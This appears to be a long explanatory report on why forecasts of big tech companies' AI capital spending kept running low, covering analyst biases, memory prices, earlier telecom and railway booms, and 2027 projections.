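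There is no particular reason why the inflation coefficient of 1.23 should fit capex, but applying it shows how much the correction could have helped. In February 2026 the consensus for that year's capex rose by $127 billion to $667 billion. Adding 1.23 times the revision gives $823 billion, which is within the $810 billion to $840 billion that the big five now look likely to spend. The match is partly luck, because the February consensus probably left out Microsoft's leases. Because the correction is a multiple of the latest revision, it also helps only once news has started to arrive. In January, when the latest revision was only $13 billion, it would have raised the estimate from $540 billion to $556 billion.

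*Information Rigidities* (Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues, 2014) uses an equivalent test for years whose outcome is still unknown, comparing each forecast revision with the one before. In forecasts of economic growth for 36 countries, it found that successive revisions of the average forecast tended to go in the same direction. Individual forecasters showed this pattern much less, so a consensus that is slow to change does not mean that each analyst is slow.

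The capex record is much thinner than this. Barron's found record upward revisions at all five companies, but those are not five separate pieces of evidence, because the same demand for AI and the same memory prices affect all of them. If n errors have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, five companies provide the equivalent of about 1.2 independent observations (5 ÷ 4.2). The records from Wall Street, TrendForce and Dell'Oro aren't independent of one another either, because they all follow the same companies through the same boom.

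The timing of the revisions also doesn't fit slow updating well. Analysts mostly waited for the companies to announce their plans before raising their 2026 estimates. If they had been gradually absorbing old news, they would have kept raising those estimates between earnings seasons.

### Cautious guidance

People who are unsure of a number tend to start from one they already have and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The economist Fuhrer found in surveys of professional forecasters and consumers that individuals underreacted to new information and seemed to stay close to a long-run average or another prominent figure. For capex, the most prominent figure is the company's own guidance.

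TrendForce's largest revisions followed company announcements. Its May increase, for example, came after Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had published higher plans (TrendForce, 2026). But TrendForce also went above company guidance, expecting Amazon's capex to exceed $230 billion when Amazon was still guiding to $200 billion. Amazon has since raised its figure to $220 billion.

Managers have some reasons to give low spending guidance. A large budget can alarm investors, as Alphabet's did in July. Suppliers also learn from it how much a customer is ready to pay. A careful finance department may count only approved projects and leave out those still under negotiation, which makes guidance low even if nobody intends it.

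The evidence that companies deliberately set their capex guidance low is weak, and they also have reasons to set it high. Investors like companies that beat their profit forecasts, but a company that exceeds its capex guidance usually has less free cash flow than investors expected. Meta's first guidance for 2023 was far too high, and companies may have exceeded their 2025 guidance because their plans changed during the year.

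Cautious guidance can explain only part of the error. Alphabet's first guidance for 2025 was too low, but it removed about half of the error in analysts' estimates. Its caution may have prolonged the other half for a few months, but it cannot explain why the estimates were so low to begin with.

### Misjudging exponential growth

People are bad at extending exponential growth by eye. In an experiment published in 1975 by the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, participants saw a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and had to estimate, without calculating, its value five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold a year, so continuing the pattern gives roughly 22,000. In such tasks, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give an answer less than a tenth of the correct one. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not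 help, nor did daily experience with growth processes.

The bias also affects financial decisions. In 2009, Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman studied it using US household surveys that asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly installments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 tends to answer 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the amount owed falls with each payment. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less.

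Professional forecasters use spreadsheets, which compound correctly. Dell'Oro made no arithmetic mistake, but its forecast of 21% annual growth was too low. The tendency to underestimate compounding could still affect which growth rates seem believable. At most, it would have led a forecaster at the start of 2025 to ignore compounding altogether and expect capex to rise each year by the same number of dollars as in 2024.

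| Forecast for 2026, made at the start of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Wall Street consensus for the big five | about $314 billion |
| 2024's dollar increase, repeated twice | $415 billion |
| 2024's percentage growth, repeated twice | $590 billion |
| Vanguard's estimate of 2026 spending | $777 billion |

The last three rows use Vanguard's series, which probably covers the same five companies. The consensus was about $100 billion below the straight-line forecast, so analysts must have expected the yearly increases to shrink, which exponential-growth bias does not explain. The bias explains at most the $175 billion difference between the second and third rows, and probably much less, since analysts had reasons unrelated to compounding to expect a slowdown. The last $187 billion is growth beyond the existing trend, which a forecaster without the bias would also have missed.

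### Demand and rivalry

Much of that extra growth came from demand that few people had predicted. Microsoft told investors in April 2026 that customers still wanted more cloud computing than it could supply, even though it had just added a gigawatt of capacity in one quarter. Epoch AI estimated in the spring that demand for tokens, the units of text that AI models process, was growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world's chips could produce was growing three- to fourfold. The comparison is rough, but demand would still be growing faster than supply even if the estimates were off by a large margin.

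Microsoft's order backlog shows how concentrated the unexpected demand was, because OpenAI's contract accounts for most of the backlog's increase over the year. At the end of March the backlog was $627 billion, 99% more than a year earlier, but growth without OpenAI was only 26%. At the end of June it was $678 billion, and Microsoft reported growth of 84%, or 25% without OpenAI. Growth was broader between March and June, when all of the increase came from customers other than the companies that develop the most advanced models.

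Companies may also choose to build more than they expect to need. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, argued in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", a remark that Silicon Canals quotes to explain why spending keeps rising. A standard formula from inventory planning makes the argument precise. A company that wants to minimize its expected losses should build enough capacity to meet demand in this share of possible futures:

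share = cost of a shortage ÷ (cost of a shortage + cost of a surplus)

If each unit of missing capacity costs the company four times as much as each unit of unused capacity, it should build for the 80th percentile of demand. An analyst who bases a capex estimate on the most likely level of demand will then be too low, even with a perfect demand forecast. The formula also fits Anthropic's opposite choice to plan near the 10th percentile, which makes sense for a company that would lose about nine times as much on each unit of unused capacity as on each unit of shortage. A young company with huge rental contracts could well be in that position.

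Competition strengthens the effect, because a company that runs short of capacity can lose customers to a competitor that has it. When one company builds more, a shortage becomes more expensive for the others, so they have reason to build more too. Forecasters who model each company separately will miss this.

Pichai made the argument in public before most of the large errors, so analysts could have taken it into account. The size of the demand was harder to know. Consensus estimates from the start of the year were too low for 2024, 2025 and 2026. If estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of three low ones in a row is 1 in 8, so luck alone could explain those errors. It does not explain why first estimates also rose by a third in a typical year of the past decade. A lasting habit of starting low seems a more likely explanation for that.

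### More equipment or higher prices

In 2026, companies bought more equipment, paid more for the same equipment, and paid for it earlier, each of which can push capex above a forecast.

Memory had the largest price increases. Dell'Oro Group's *AI Infrastructure Buildouts and Memory Cost Inflation Drove Data Center Capex Higher* (2026) reported that memory and storage prices had substantially raised server costs in the first quarter. Baron Fung expected these increases to remain a major cause of capex growth all year, according to tEDmag's *Global Data Center Capex Projection Passes $1 Trillion*. DRAM, the working memory in computers, contributed more than AI accelerators to first-quarter growth in data-center component sales, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Data Centre IT Semiconductor Revenue Surges 116%*.

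TrendForce's October forecast shows how much prices and payment dates can change a projection, even without more equipment. It raised expected 2027 capex growth at the nine largest cloud companies from 50% to 60%, according to 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026). TrendForce's reasons were that complete servers would cost more, shortages were pushing up quotes for components, and some suppliers wanted payment in advance to guarantee delivery.

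TrendForce's forecast for total 2027 capex rose by about $200 billion, from $1.33 trillion to $1.53 trillion. A higher 2026 forecast accounts for $105 billion of the increase, and faster growth in 2027 accounts for $96 billion. The 2026 forecast seems to have risen mostly for reasons other than server shipments. TrendForce published *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) in early August. By October, it had raised its 2026 forecast by 8% for capex but only about 1% for AI server shipments.

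The same October forecast contains enough figures to separate price from volume for AI servers in 2027:

| | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI server revenue | $479 billion | $920 billion | +92% |
| Servers shipped (2026 = 100) | 100 | 136 | +36% |
| Revenue per server (2026 = 100) | 100 | 141 | +41% |

The last row is revenue growth divided by shipment growth (1.92 ÷ 1.36 = 1.41). If revenue per server stayed at its 2026 level, 36% more servers would bring in $651 billion, an increase of $172 billion. The other $269 billion, or 61% of the total increase, comes from higher revenue per server.

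This result depends heavily on the shipment forecast. Lee's *AI computing power propels tech sector to US$30 trillion* (2026) reports that Taiwan's Market Intelligence & Consulting Institute expects AI server shipments to grow by only 17.8% in 2027, to 5.4 million. With that growth rate and TrendForce's revenue figures, revenue per server would rise by 63% and account for about four-fifths of the revenue increase. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) puts 2027 shipments at 4.65 million, so these firms evidently don't count the same machines.

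Revenue per server also reflects both inflation and improvements in what each server can do. S&P Global (2026) attributed a forecast 75% rise in the average price of servers from Quanta, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to the higher value of systems with advanced AI chips. For all servers in 2026, IDC's *Servers Market Insights* forecasts 54% more revenue from about 12% more machines, and attributes most of the growth to the combination of richer configurations and higher component costs. By contrast, Dell's AI server revenue doubled in the quarter to July mainly because it sold more units, and higher prices contributed less, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

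Two companies have put a dollar figure on component costs. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its $190 billion plan for 2026 to higher component prices, as Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported, and Amazon attributed its $20 billion increase in July to memory costs. These amounts are 13% and 9% of the companies' plans, and together they equal about a fifth of the $220 billion by which the January consensus was too low. If prices added 9% to 13% at all of the big five, the total would be $70 billion to $105 billion, or about a third to a half of that $220 billion.

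That estimate could be too high, because analysts in January knew memory prices were already rising and may have allowed for some of the increase. It could also be too low. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated in August that memory and storage chips would make up 47% of the nine cloud companies' capex in 2026, and forecast that contract prices for server DRAM would rise by about 270% during the year. Even if the average price of memory only doubled, the increase would account for about 23% of capex, well above the shares Microsoft and Amazon reported. Large buyers may have fixed some of their prices earlier, and Microsoft's figure dates from April, before some of the increases.

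TrendForce's 68% memory share for 2027 is hard to believe. Its August forecasts imply that the nine companies would spend about $940 billion on memory that year. Gartner (2026) expects worldwide memory revenue of $837 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Unless the 2027 total is far above $1 trillion, the nine companies would be buying nearly all the memory sold worldwide, leaving little for phones, laptops and other companies' servers. The 2026 figures are more plausible because they put the nine companies' purchases at about half of the worldwide total.

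Memory makers cannot expand production quickly, so when cloud companies order more, they also push up the price that all of them pay. A forecaster who underestimated demand would therefore have underestimated prices too. Nobody has published a figure for how much 2026 spending companies brought forward to avoid later price increases.

### Which errors are likely to repeat

Slow updating implies that estimates for 2027 are still too low, because analysts were raising them as recently as early November. The same equation predicts that once revisions turn downward, estimates will be too high and will keep falling for a while. Microsoft's October cut is not yet such a turn, because it reflects late deliveries.

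If companies continued to give cautious guidance, analysts' estimates would be somewhat too low after the first announcements for 2027. The effect may be shrinking, since companies' first guidance for 2026 looks more accurate than their first guidance for 2025. Exponential-growth bias matters mainly for forecasts several years ahead, and only if growth continues at a steady percentage.

Demand surprises have no predictable direction. Forecasters raise their estimates after a run of good news, and the next surprise can just as easily be bad. The asymmetry Pichai described does push spending upward, but only while companies believe that a shortage of capacity would cost them more than a surplus. Weak AI revenue or expensive borrowing could quickly change that belief.

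Memory prices could make new estimates too low or too high. TrendForce thinks contract prices for the memory used in AI chips could rise another 70% to 140% in 2027, although some long-term memory contracts now include price ceilings. If prices fell instead, capex could be lower than forecast even if companies installed every server they had planned.

Advance payments move spending from one year into the year before. Suppose a company's purchases grow by 20% a year, from $100 billion in 2027 to $120 billion in 2028 and $144 billion in 2029. If it starts paying 10% of each order a year early in 2027, it pays $112 billion that year and $122 billion in 2028. Its spending grows by only 9% in 2028 although its purchases still grow by 20%, so a forecast extrapolated from 2027 would be too high.

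Unfinished projects could also bring capex below estimates that assume steady purchases. DIGITIMES reports that a power shortage has left North American AI data centers with large inventories of unfinished work. Companies have already paid for some of the equipment for these projects, and they may put it into service before ordering more.

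## Predicted slowdowns since 2023 and the ends of earlier booms

Hyperscaler capex has grown every year since 2023, when it was flat, so no prediction of a fall has yet been correct. The best-known warnings mostly argued that the spending would not pay off, which rising capex does not refute. Earlier booms in railways and telecommunications show how badly extrapolation fails when growth stops, but they are little help in predicting when it will stop.

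### Sequoia's revenue gap

In September 2023, the venture capitalist David Cahn calculated in *AI's $200B Question* how much AI products would have to earn to pay for the chips companies were buying. Cahn works at Sequoia Capital, which invests in startups that rent computing power, so a glut of chips would help many of the companies it backs.

Nvidia was on course to sell about $50 billion of AI chips a year. Cahn doubled that to cover the other costs of a data center, mainly energy. He doubled it again so that the businesses using the chips could keep half of their revenue as profit margin:

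revenue needed = Nvidia's yearly AI chip sales × 2 × 2

The result was $200 billion. Cahn then credited OpenAI and ten large technology companies with about $70 billion of AI revenue, an assumption he called extremely generous, and still found a gap of more than $125 billion. He concluded that companies were building too much capacity and that the shortage of chips would turn into a glut.

He has repeated the calculation three times, most recently in *AI’s $1.5T Question* (2026).

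| Date | Yearly data center spending implied | Revenue needed to pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | $420 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion |

The revenue in the last column is what one year's equipment has to earn over its whole life. If equipment earns money evenly for five years, $200 billion is $40 billion a year, less than the $70 billion Cahn assumed. Revenue would have to reach $200 billion a year only if companies kept buying the same amount every year for five years. So the gap measured how much AI revenue had to grow, but not how soon, and it could not be used to predict when spending would fall.

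Cahn came closer to a forecast in June 2024, in Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*. He wrote that the chip shortage had mostly ended and that customers were stockpiling. He expected Nvidia's next chip, the B100, to bring "a final surge in demand", and he expected a reset once stockpiles were large enough. He gave no date for the reset, but more than two years later it has not come. The big four spent 66% more in 2025 than in 2024, and in July 2026 Microsoft was still short of capacity.

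He also expected competition to push chip rental prices down toward the cost of running the chips, and better new chips to make old ones lose value quickly. FactSet found good prices for older Nvidia chips, which counts against both predictions for now, although the current shortage is supporting those prices.

By December 2025 Cahn no longer expected weak demand. In *AI in 2026* he called demand from the largest companies stronger than ever and predicted a "Year of Delays" because suppliers could not keep up. TSMC's revenue, for example, had grown 50% since 2022, but its capex had grown only 10%. Some delays followed, at Microsoft's suppliers and probably at OpenAI's site in Abilene. They did little to reduce total spending, partly because the same shortages raised prices.

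Cahn now sees a clearer path to revenue because of AI coding tools and the growth of Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was rumored to be $60 billion in July. But earning $1.5 trillion over five years means earning $300 billion a year from one year's equipment alone. He has so far been wrong to expect a reset, but his doubt about whether the revenue will arrive is unresolved.

### Goldman Sachs's doubts in June 2024

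*Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), a Goldman Sachs report, presents opposing views on whether about $1 trillion of planned AI spending would pay off. The big four alone have since spent more than that on capex of all kinds.

Jim Covello, Goldman's head of global equity research, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. He argued that earlier technologies such as online shopping were cheaper from the start than what they replaced, whereas AI was expensive. His own team had found that AI could update its company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost. He also doubted that costs would fall much, because Nvidia had no serious competitor to force its prices down.

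MIT economist Daron Acemoglu doubted the benefits for a different reason, estimating that companies could profitably automate only 4.6% of all tasks within ten years. Research suggested that AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the economy, and he estimated that 23% of those could be profitably automated in that time. With average labor savings of 27% on each, he expected productivity to rise by at most 0.66% over the decade. Goldman economist Joseph Briggs expected about 9%, mainly because he assumed that AI would eventually automate 25% of tasks and create new work.

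Neither skeptic predicted that spending would soon fall. Acemoglu said economic theory pointed to an investment boom in which some of the money would be wasted. Covello said the largest companies had to keep spending as long as their competitors did. He advised investors to hold shares in chip makers, utilities and hyperscalers, and expected cuts only when corporate profits weakened. He predicted the direction of capex more accurately than most analysts who were optimistic about AI.

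Covello was less accurate about investors' patience. He guessed that their enthusiasm might begin to fade within 12 to 18 months if important uses did not appear, but the average stock in Goldman Sachs' group of AI infrastructure companies gained 44% in 2025 through mid-December. He had also predicted that hyperscalers would control their spending if their shares did badly for long enough. Lichtenberg (2026), in *At some point you've got to make money*, reported that the shares lagged but the companies spent more.

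In June 2026 Covello conceded that consumers had taken up AI far faster than he expected, but he thought profits were now further off. He said companies were losing more money on AI than they had been two years before and had more spending to recover.

Later events have also supported only part of the optimists' case. In 2024, Eric Sheridan, who covers internet companies at Goldman Sachs, was reassured that cloud companies were spending a little over 30% of their cloud revenue on capex, in line with earlier investment cycles. By 2025 the figure at AWS had passed 75%, according to Platformonomics. Brook Dane, a fund manager at Goldman, warned around the same time that companies were "massively overspending" if AI proved useful only for coding and customer service. Coding has since become one of the main sources of AI revenue, and yearly spending is about three times what it was then.

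### Microsoft's pause

The strongest sign of a slowdown came from Microsoft, one of the hyperscalers. In late December 2024 it disclosed that it was pausing the later phases of a large data center project in Wisconsin. In April 2025 it slowed projects in Ohio, and Noelle Walsh, who ran its cloud operations, wrote that it was "slowing or pausing some early-stage projects" (Fortune, 2025).

On Microsoft's January 2025 earnings call, Amy Hood said capex would grow more slowly in fiscal 2026, which began that July, than in fiscal 2025. Microsoft was short of AI capacity at the time, but she expected supply to roughly match near-term demand by the end of June.

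In February, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen found that Microsoft was also canceling leases, which totaled a couple of hundred megawatts. They described its position as one of "oversupply", according to Gizmodo's *Analysts Notice Microsoft Quietly Cancelling Data Center Leases*. *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025) reported that the company was moving some planned international spending to the United States. Data Center Dynamics (2025) reported that by late March TD Cowen had counted 2 gigawatts of canceled or deferred projects in the United States and Europe. OpenAI's total operating capacity at the end of 2025 was slightly less than that.

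Microsoft's capex fell from $22.6 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $21.4 billion in the next, then began to climb again. In October 2025 Hood reversed her forecast, saying that capex would grow faster in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025 and that Microsoft would be short of capacity until at least the middle of 2026. "We know we're behind," she said, according to Directions on Microsoft.

| Microsoft's fiscal year | Capex | Growth |
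|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $55.7 billion | – |
| 2025 | about $88 billion | 58% |
| 2026 | $145.3 billion | 65% |

The January forecast was close in dollar terms. It implied spending below about $139 billion, the level at which growth would have matched fiscal 2025, and Microsoft exceeded that by only 4% or 5%. The larger mistake was about demand. Hood knew Microsoft's orders, contracts and building schedule better than any outsider, yet she expected an end to a shortage that still existed a year and a half later.

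Microsoft's retreat did not reduce spending across the industry either. Google took over some of the capacity abroad and Meta some in the United States, according to Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*. The dropped leases were therefore partly a transfer of capacity between companies, and did not show that demand was falling.

Platformonomics points out that Microsoft was renegotiating its relationship with OpenAI at the time so that OpenAI could use other suppliers. That may explain part of the pause. If so, Microsoft was deciding how much of OpenAI's computing capacity to build itself, and some of the rest later went to Oracle under a $300 billion contract.

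### The DeepSeek sell-off

On January 27, 2025, two days before Hood's forecast, investors sold technology shares after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released an AI model that seemed to match American ones at a much lower cost. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17%, wiping out $589 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, and Oracle, Broadcom and Arm each fell by more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*.

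Investors feared that if a good model needed far fewer chips, the companies building data centers had ordered too many. That follows only if people's use of AI does not grow enough to make up for the savings. Suppose AI becomes k times cheaper to run, and each 1% fall in price raises use by about ε%. Then:

new spending ÷ old spending = k^(ε − 1)

Tom's Hardware put DeepSeek's hardware cost at one-eleventh of its rivals'. If the price elasticity of demand for computing were 0.5, a cost reduction of that size would cut spending by 70%. If it were 1.5, spending would more than triple. Nobody had measured this elasticity, so the same improvement could justify either selling Nvidia's shares or buying more of them.

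Within two weeks, Alphabet and Amazon had announced 2025 budgets far above their 2024 spending, and both later raised them. Growth since then is consistent with a high price elasticity of demand (ε) but does not establish it, because better models and new uses would have raised demand even at constant prices.

In the sell-off, investors judged that chip demand would disappoint, and they were wrong about the next two years. Share prices also reflect expected profits much further ahead, and capex in 2025 and 2026 cannot show whether investors were wrong about those.

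### Falling spending and poor returns

A forecast that spending will fall can be checked only if it gives a date. Jander's April 2025 prediction of a 20% to 30% drop in 2026 was specific enough to check, and it was clearly wrong. Hood's forecast also covered a set period, fiscal 2026. Cahn predicted a reset without saying when, so he could still claim to have been early.

It will take years to learn whether the spending pays off. A company that bought servers in 2024 and expects to use them for six years has until 2030 to recover their cost, and longer to recover the cost of the data centers that house them. More capex in the meantime does not show that the earlier capex was profitable, and it may make any eventual losses larger.

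Investment can collapse even if a technology later succeeds, as happened with the internet. Sheridan noted that the Netscape web browser appeared in the mid-1990s and that share prices peaked in 2000, but that returns on the capital invested turned positive only around 2010. Investment can also rise for years in a technology that never earns an adequate return.

If the doubts about returns are right, spending will eventually fall, since companies will not fund losses forever. Sheridan argued that most past bubbles ended because capital became much more expensive or customers' demand weakened, not because companies lost patience with a slow payoff. If he is right, then until one of those two things happens, evidence of poor returns is little help in predicting when spending will fall.

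### The telecom boom and the 100-day claim

The telecom boom of the late 1990s is the closest modern case of an industry building infrastructure based on an extrapolated growth rate. In April 1998, the US Commerce Department said in a report on the digital economy that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The claim came from UUNET, a network company owned by the telecom group WorldCom, and executives and analysts repeated it for years.

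Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold a year. Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, researchers at AT&T, published a much lower estimate the same year, based on what data they could find. In their later figures, US internet backbone traffic rose from about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 1996 to between 20,000 and 35,000 at the end of 2000.

| | Yearly growth | Growth from end of 1996 to end of 2000 |
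|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 100 days | 12.5-fold | about 25,000-fold |
| Odlyzko and Coffman's estimates | 1.9- to 2.2-fold | 13- to 23-fold |

The claim had once been nearly true. Traffic grew about tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, when the web was new to most people, but growth then slowed to about a doubling each year. People who kept quoting the old rate were extrapolating from two exceptional years. Network companies kept their traffic figures private, so few outsiders could see that growth had slowed, and Odlyzko's correction had little effect on investment.

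US telecom companies roughly doubled their yearly capex between 1996 and 2000, to about $118 billion according to the trade association USTelecom. By 2003 it had fallen to about $57 billion. Most of the drop came in 2002, when WorldCom and its competitor Global Crossing went bankrupt.

Capex had grown by about 19% a year since 1996. Extending that trend for three more years would have predicted nearly $200 billion in 2003, 3.5 times what the companies spent. By comparison, Dell'Oro's January 2022 forecast for 2026, the least accurate in its record, is too low by a factor of 2.9.

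Hyperscaler capex has been growing far faster than telecom capex did, so a similar reversal would produce a much larger error in forecasts that extend the trend. If spending fell by half over three years and a forecaster had projected growth of 72% a year, the forecast for the third year would be about ten times too high.

Investment collapsed even though traffic kept roughly doubling every year. Carriers had laid far more fiber than they needed, and new equipment could send many more signals down each strand. TeleGeography, a research firm, estimated in 2002 that customers were using only about 3% of the installed fiber. Carriers could therefore serve years of growth without laying much more.

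Unlike with the fiber networks, there is no sign that 97% of AI chips sit unused, and Microsoft and Amazon say they could sell more computing power than they have. But the telecom case shows that capex can fall even while use grows fast, if capacity grows faster still. Capex is easy to check because the companies publish audited accounts. Outsiders can only roughly measure whether demand for tokens is growing tenfold a year, the estimate most like the 100-day claim.

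### British railways in the 1840s

Britain's railway boom took up a much larger share of the economy. Parliament approved about 9,500 miles of new line in 1846 alone, and about a third of that was never built. Railway investment peaked in 1847 at roughly 7% of national income and had fallen at least two-thirds by the early 1850s.

Share prices had peaked in 1845, two years before investment did. Investors paid only a small deposit when they bought new shares, and the companies called for the rest as construction went on. Much of the spending in 1846 and 1847 was therefore already committed when the market turned. Hyperscalers' purchase commitments could likewise keep capex high for some time after the companies decide to spend less.

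Falling share prices are a poor predictor of falling investment. Share prices fell before railway investment did, and the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, before the main fall in telecom capex. But the DeepSeek sell-off came before a record year of spending. The sell-off in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 could be followed by either outcome.

Odlyzko, who later studied this boom as well, argued in 2010 that investors could have known better. Reliable traffic and revenue figures showed that demand would not cover the cost of all the new lines, and the boom had prominent critics. Investors ignored the figures until the lines opened and the revenue did not appear. They could have predicted from the available information that the boom would end badly, but not when.

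### Peak investment as a share of the economy

Another way to judge when a boom might end is to compare its size with that of earlier ones. Goldman Sachs found in August 2026 that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies had peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP. It expected US AI investment to reach 1.8% of GDP in 2026, 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028.

This range suggests that AI investment is not yet unusually large, but it is too wide to predict when investment will peak. At present, 2% of US GDP is about $650 billion a year and 5% is about $1.6 trillion. If AI investment grew by 70% a year and the economy by 5%, AI investment would pass 2% of GDP early in 2027 and 5% around the start of 2029. A peak between those dates would fit the historical pattern. A later peak would too, because investment in Britain's railways went well above the range, although that figure may not measure quite the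 same thing.

Goldman also tracks indicators that tend to move before AI capex does, including imports of chip-making equipment into Taiwan and South Korea, memory prices and the cost of renting AI chips. In August all of them were near the top of their range since 2022. They may well signal a slowdown a few months ahead, but AI capex has not fallen steeply since 2022, so nobody knows how they would move before such a fall.

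S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) divides investment cycles into four phases:

- **Build:** companies invest more because they expect new capital to earn higher returns.
- **Stretch:** investment keeps rising even as central banks raise interest rates.
- **Overshoot:** the next investment no longer earns more than it costs to finance.
- **Digest:** companies invest less while they absorb what they have built.

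The telecom boom fits this sequence well. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from mid-1999 to May 2000, and telecom capex still peaked in 2000.

The overshoot phase is much harder to recognize while it is happening, because that requires knowing the return on the latest investment, and companies report only their overall results. Suppose a company's first $100 billion earns 15% a year, its next $100 billion earns 6%, and financing costs 8%. The second investment loses money, but the company's average return is 10.5%, so its accounts still look healthy. By the time the average falls below 8%, the company may have made several more unprofitable investments.

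S&P Global also finds that capex is higher relative to depreciation than at the peak of any earlier cycle, including the dot-com boom. This is partly because depreciation lags capex by several years, so the ratio rises whenever spending grows quickly, whether or not the new equipment will be profitable.

### What a few famous busts can support

The railway and telecom booms are famous because they ended in crashes. Booms that leveled off gradually attract less attention, so a list of well-known booms makes a crash look more likely than it is. Even if these two had been picked at random, they would be weak evidence about how often booms crash. If only 22% of all investment booms ended in a crash, two picked at random would both have crashed about 5% of the time.

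The two earlier booms also give almost no basis for dating an AI peak, because there are only two and both were chosen because they crashed. Investment in each peaked roughly three to four years after it took off. Counting from the start of 2024, when growth at the big four became steep, that would put the AI peak in 2027.

Hyperscalers also have much stronger finances than the telecom companies did. Many of the new carriers of the 1990s had little income and built their networks with borrowed money, so they had to stop building when lenders and investors withdrew. Kash Rangan, a Goldman software analyst, argued in 2024 that AI was a safer boom because established companies with large customer bases were leading it. In 2025 the big four generated about $580 billion in operating cash flow, according to Platformonomics, and their capex equaled 72% of that.

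That cushion is shrinking, with Amazon already spending more cash than its operations bring in. S&P Global sees the main risk as a shift from cash to debt before the investments prove profitable. It judges that the AI buildout is not yet as financially fragile as the dot-com buildout was.

Strong finances make a forced stop less likely, but they do not guarantee that spending will continue. A solvent hyperscaler can still cut its budget, as Meta did in 2023, and Microsoft's pause shows how quickly such a company can give up planned capacity. Oracle, the neoclouds and the AI laboratories have less choice because they depend more on borrowed money, outside investors or a few large customers. In this respect, they resemble the telecom carriers more closely than the big four do.

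## Projections for 2027 to 2030 and how they could be paid for

Most forecasts since the summer of 2026 put the capital expenditure of the largest US technology companies at $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion in 2027, compared with roughly $800 billion in 2026. For 2030, Wall Street's consensus is about $1.2 trillion for the big five, but growth at the pace since 2023 would take their spending to $6.7 trillion. The companies could probably pay for the lower figure out of their own cash flow, but for the higher one they would have to borrow more in a year than all companies with good credit ratings combined do now.

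### Forecasts for 2027

Goldman Sachs has used two methods to project 2027 spending. Its base case in June was $1.1 trillion and assumed that added investment in AI infrastructure would reach 2% to 3% of GDP, as in the railway and car booms. Its high case was $1.4 trillion, 龙 reported, and was based on how much the companies could finance from their own cash and by selling investment-grade bonds, the debt of borrowers with good credit ratings. By September, Goldman expected $1.2 trillion, 54% more than in 2026. It also warned that funding needs and infrastructure limits could slow growth after that, according to 新浪财经 (2026).

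Morgan Stanley also forecasts $1.2 trillion for 2027, but its forecast is more cautious than Goldman's. It covers cloud companies worldwide and implies growth of only 30%, from about $920 billion in 2026. It was still $170 billion higher than the bank's estimate before the second-quarter results, according to 观点网's *摩根士丹利预计2027年全球云计算资本支出达1.2万亿美元* (2026).

The credit rating agency S&P has raised its projection by more. It previously expected the big five to reach $1 trillion by 2029, according to Fi-Desk's *Ratings & Analysis* (2026). In *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), S&P now projects spending above $1.3 trillion by 2027, although it adds SpaceX to the group.

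The highest published forecast for 2027 is TrendForce's $1.53 trillion for nine companies, which Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* also reported. If the big five account for nearly 90% of that total, as they did in TrendForce's August forecast for 2026, their share would be a little under $1.4 trillion. This is about the same as Goldman's high case, but part of TrendForce's figure reflects higher prices and earlier payment.

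*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses signed contracts, leases and company statements to estimate spending of $285 billion by Amazon, $255 billion by Alphabet, $250 billion by Microsoft, $195 billion by Meta and $105 billion by Oracle, a total of $1.09 trillion. Fitzgerald thinks the big four alone will probably spend $1 trillion.

| Published in 2026 | Forecaster | Companies | 2027 forecast | Method |
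|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Goldman Sachs, base case | Big five | $1.1 trillion | Added AI investment at 2–3% of GDP |
| June | Goldman Sachs, high case | Big five | $1.4 trillion | Limit of cash flow and investment-grade borrowing |
| June | Wachter and Wachter | Big five | $1.09 trillion | Contracts, leases and company statements |
| Summer | Consensus, from Vanguard | Probably the big five | about $1.1 trillion | Average of analysts' forecasts |
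| August | Morgan Stanley | Cloud companies worldwide | $1.2 trillion | Not given |
| August | S&P Global Ratings | Big five and SpaceX | Over $1.3 trillion | Credit models of each company |
| September | Goldman Sachs | Big five | $1.2 trillion | Not given |
| October | TrendForce | Big five and four Chinese companies | $1.53 trillion | Company plans, component prices and payment dates |

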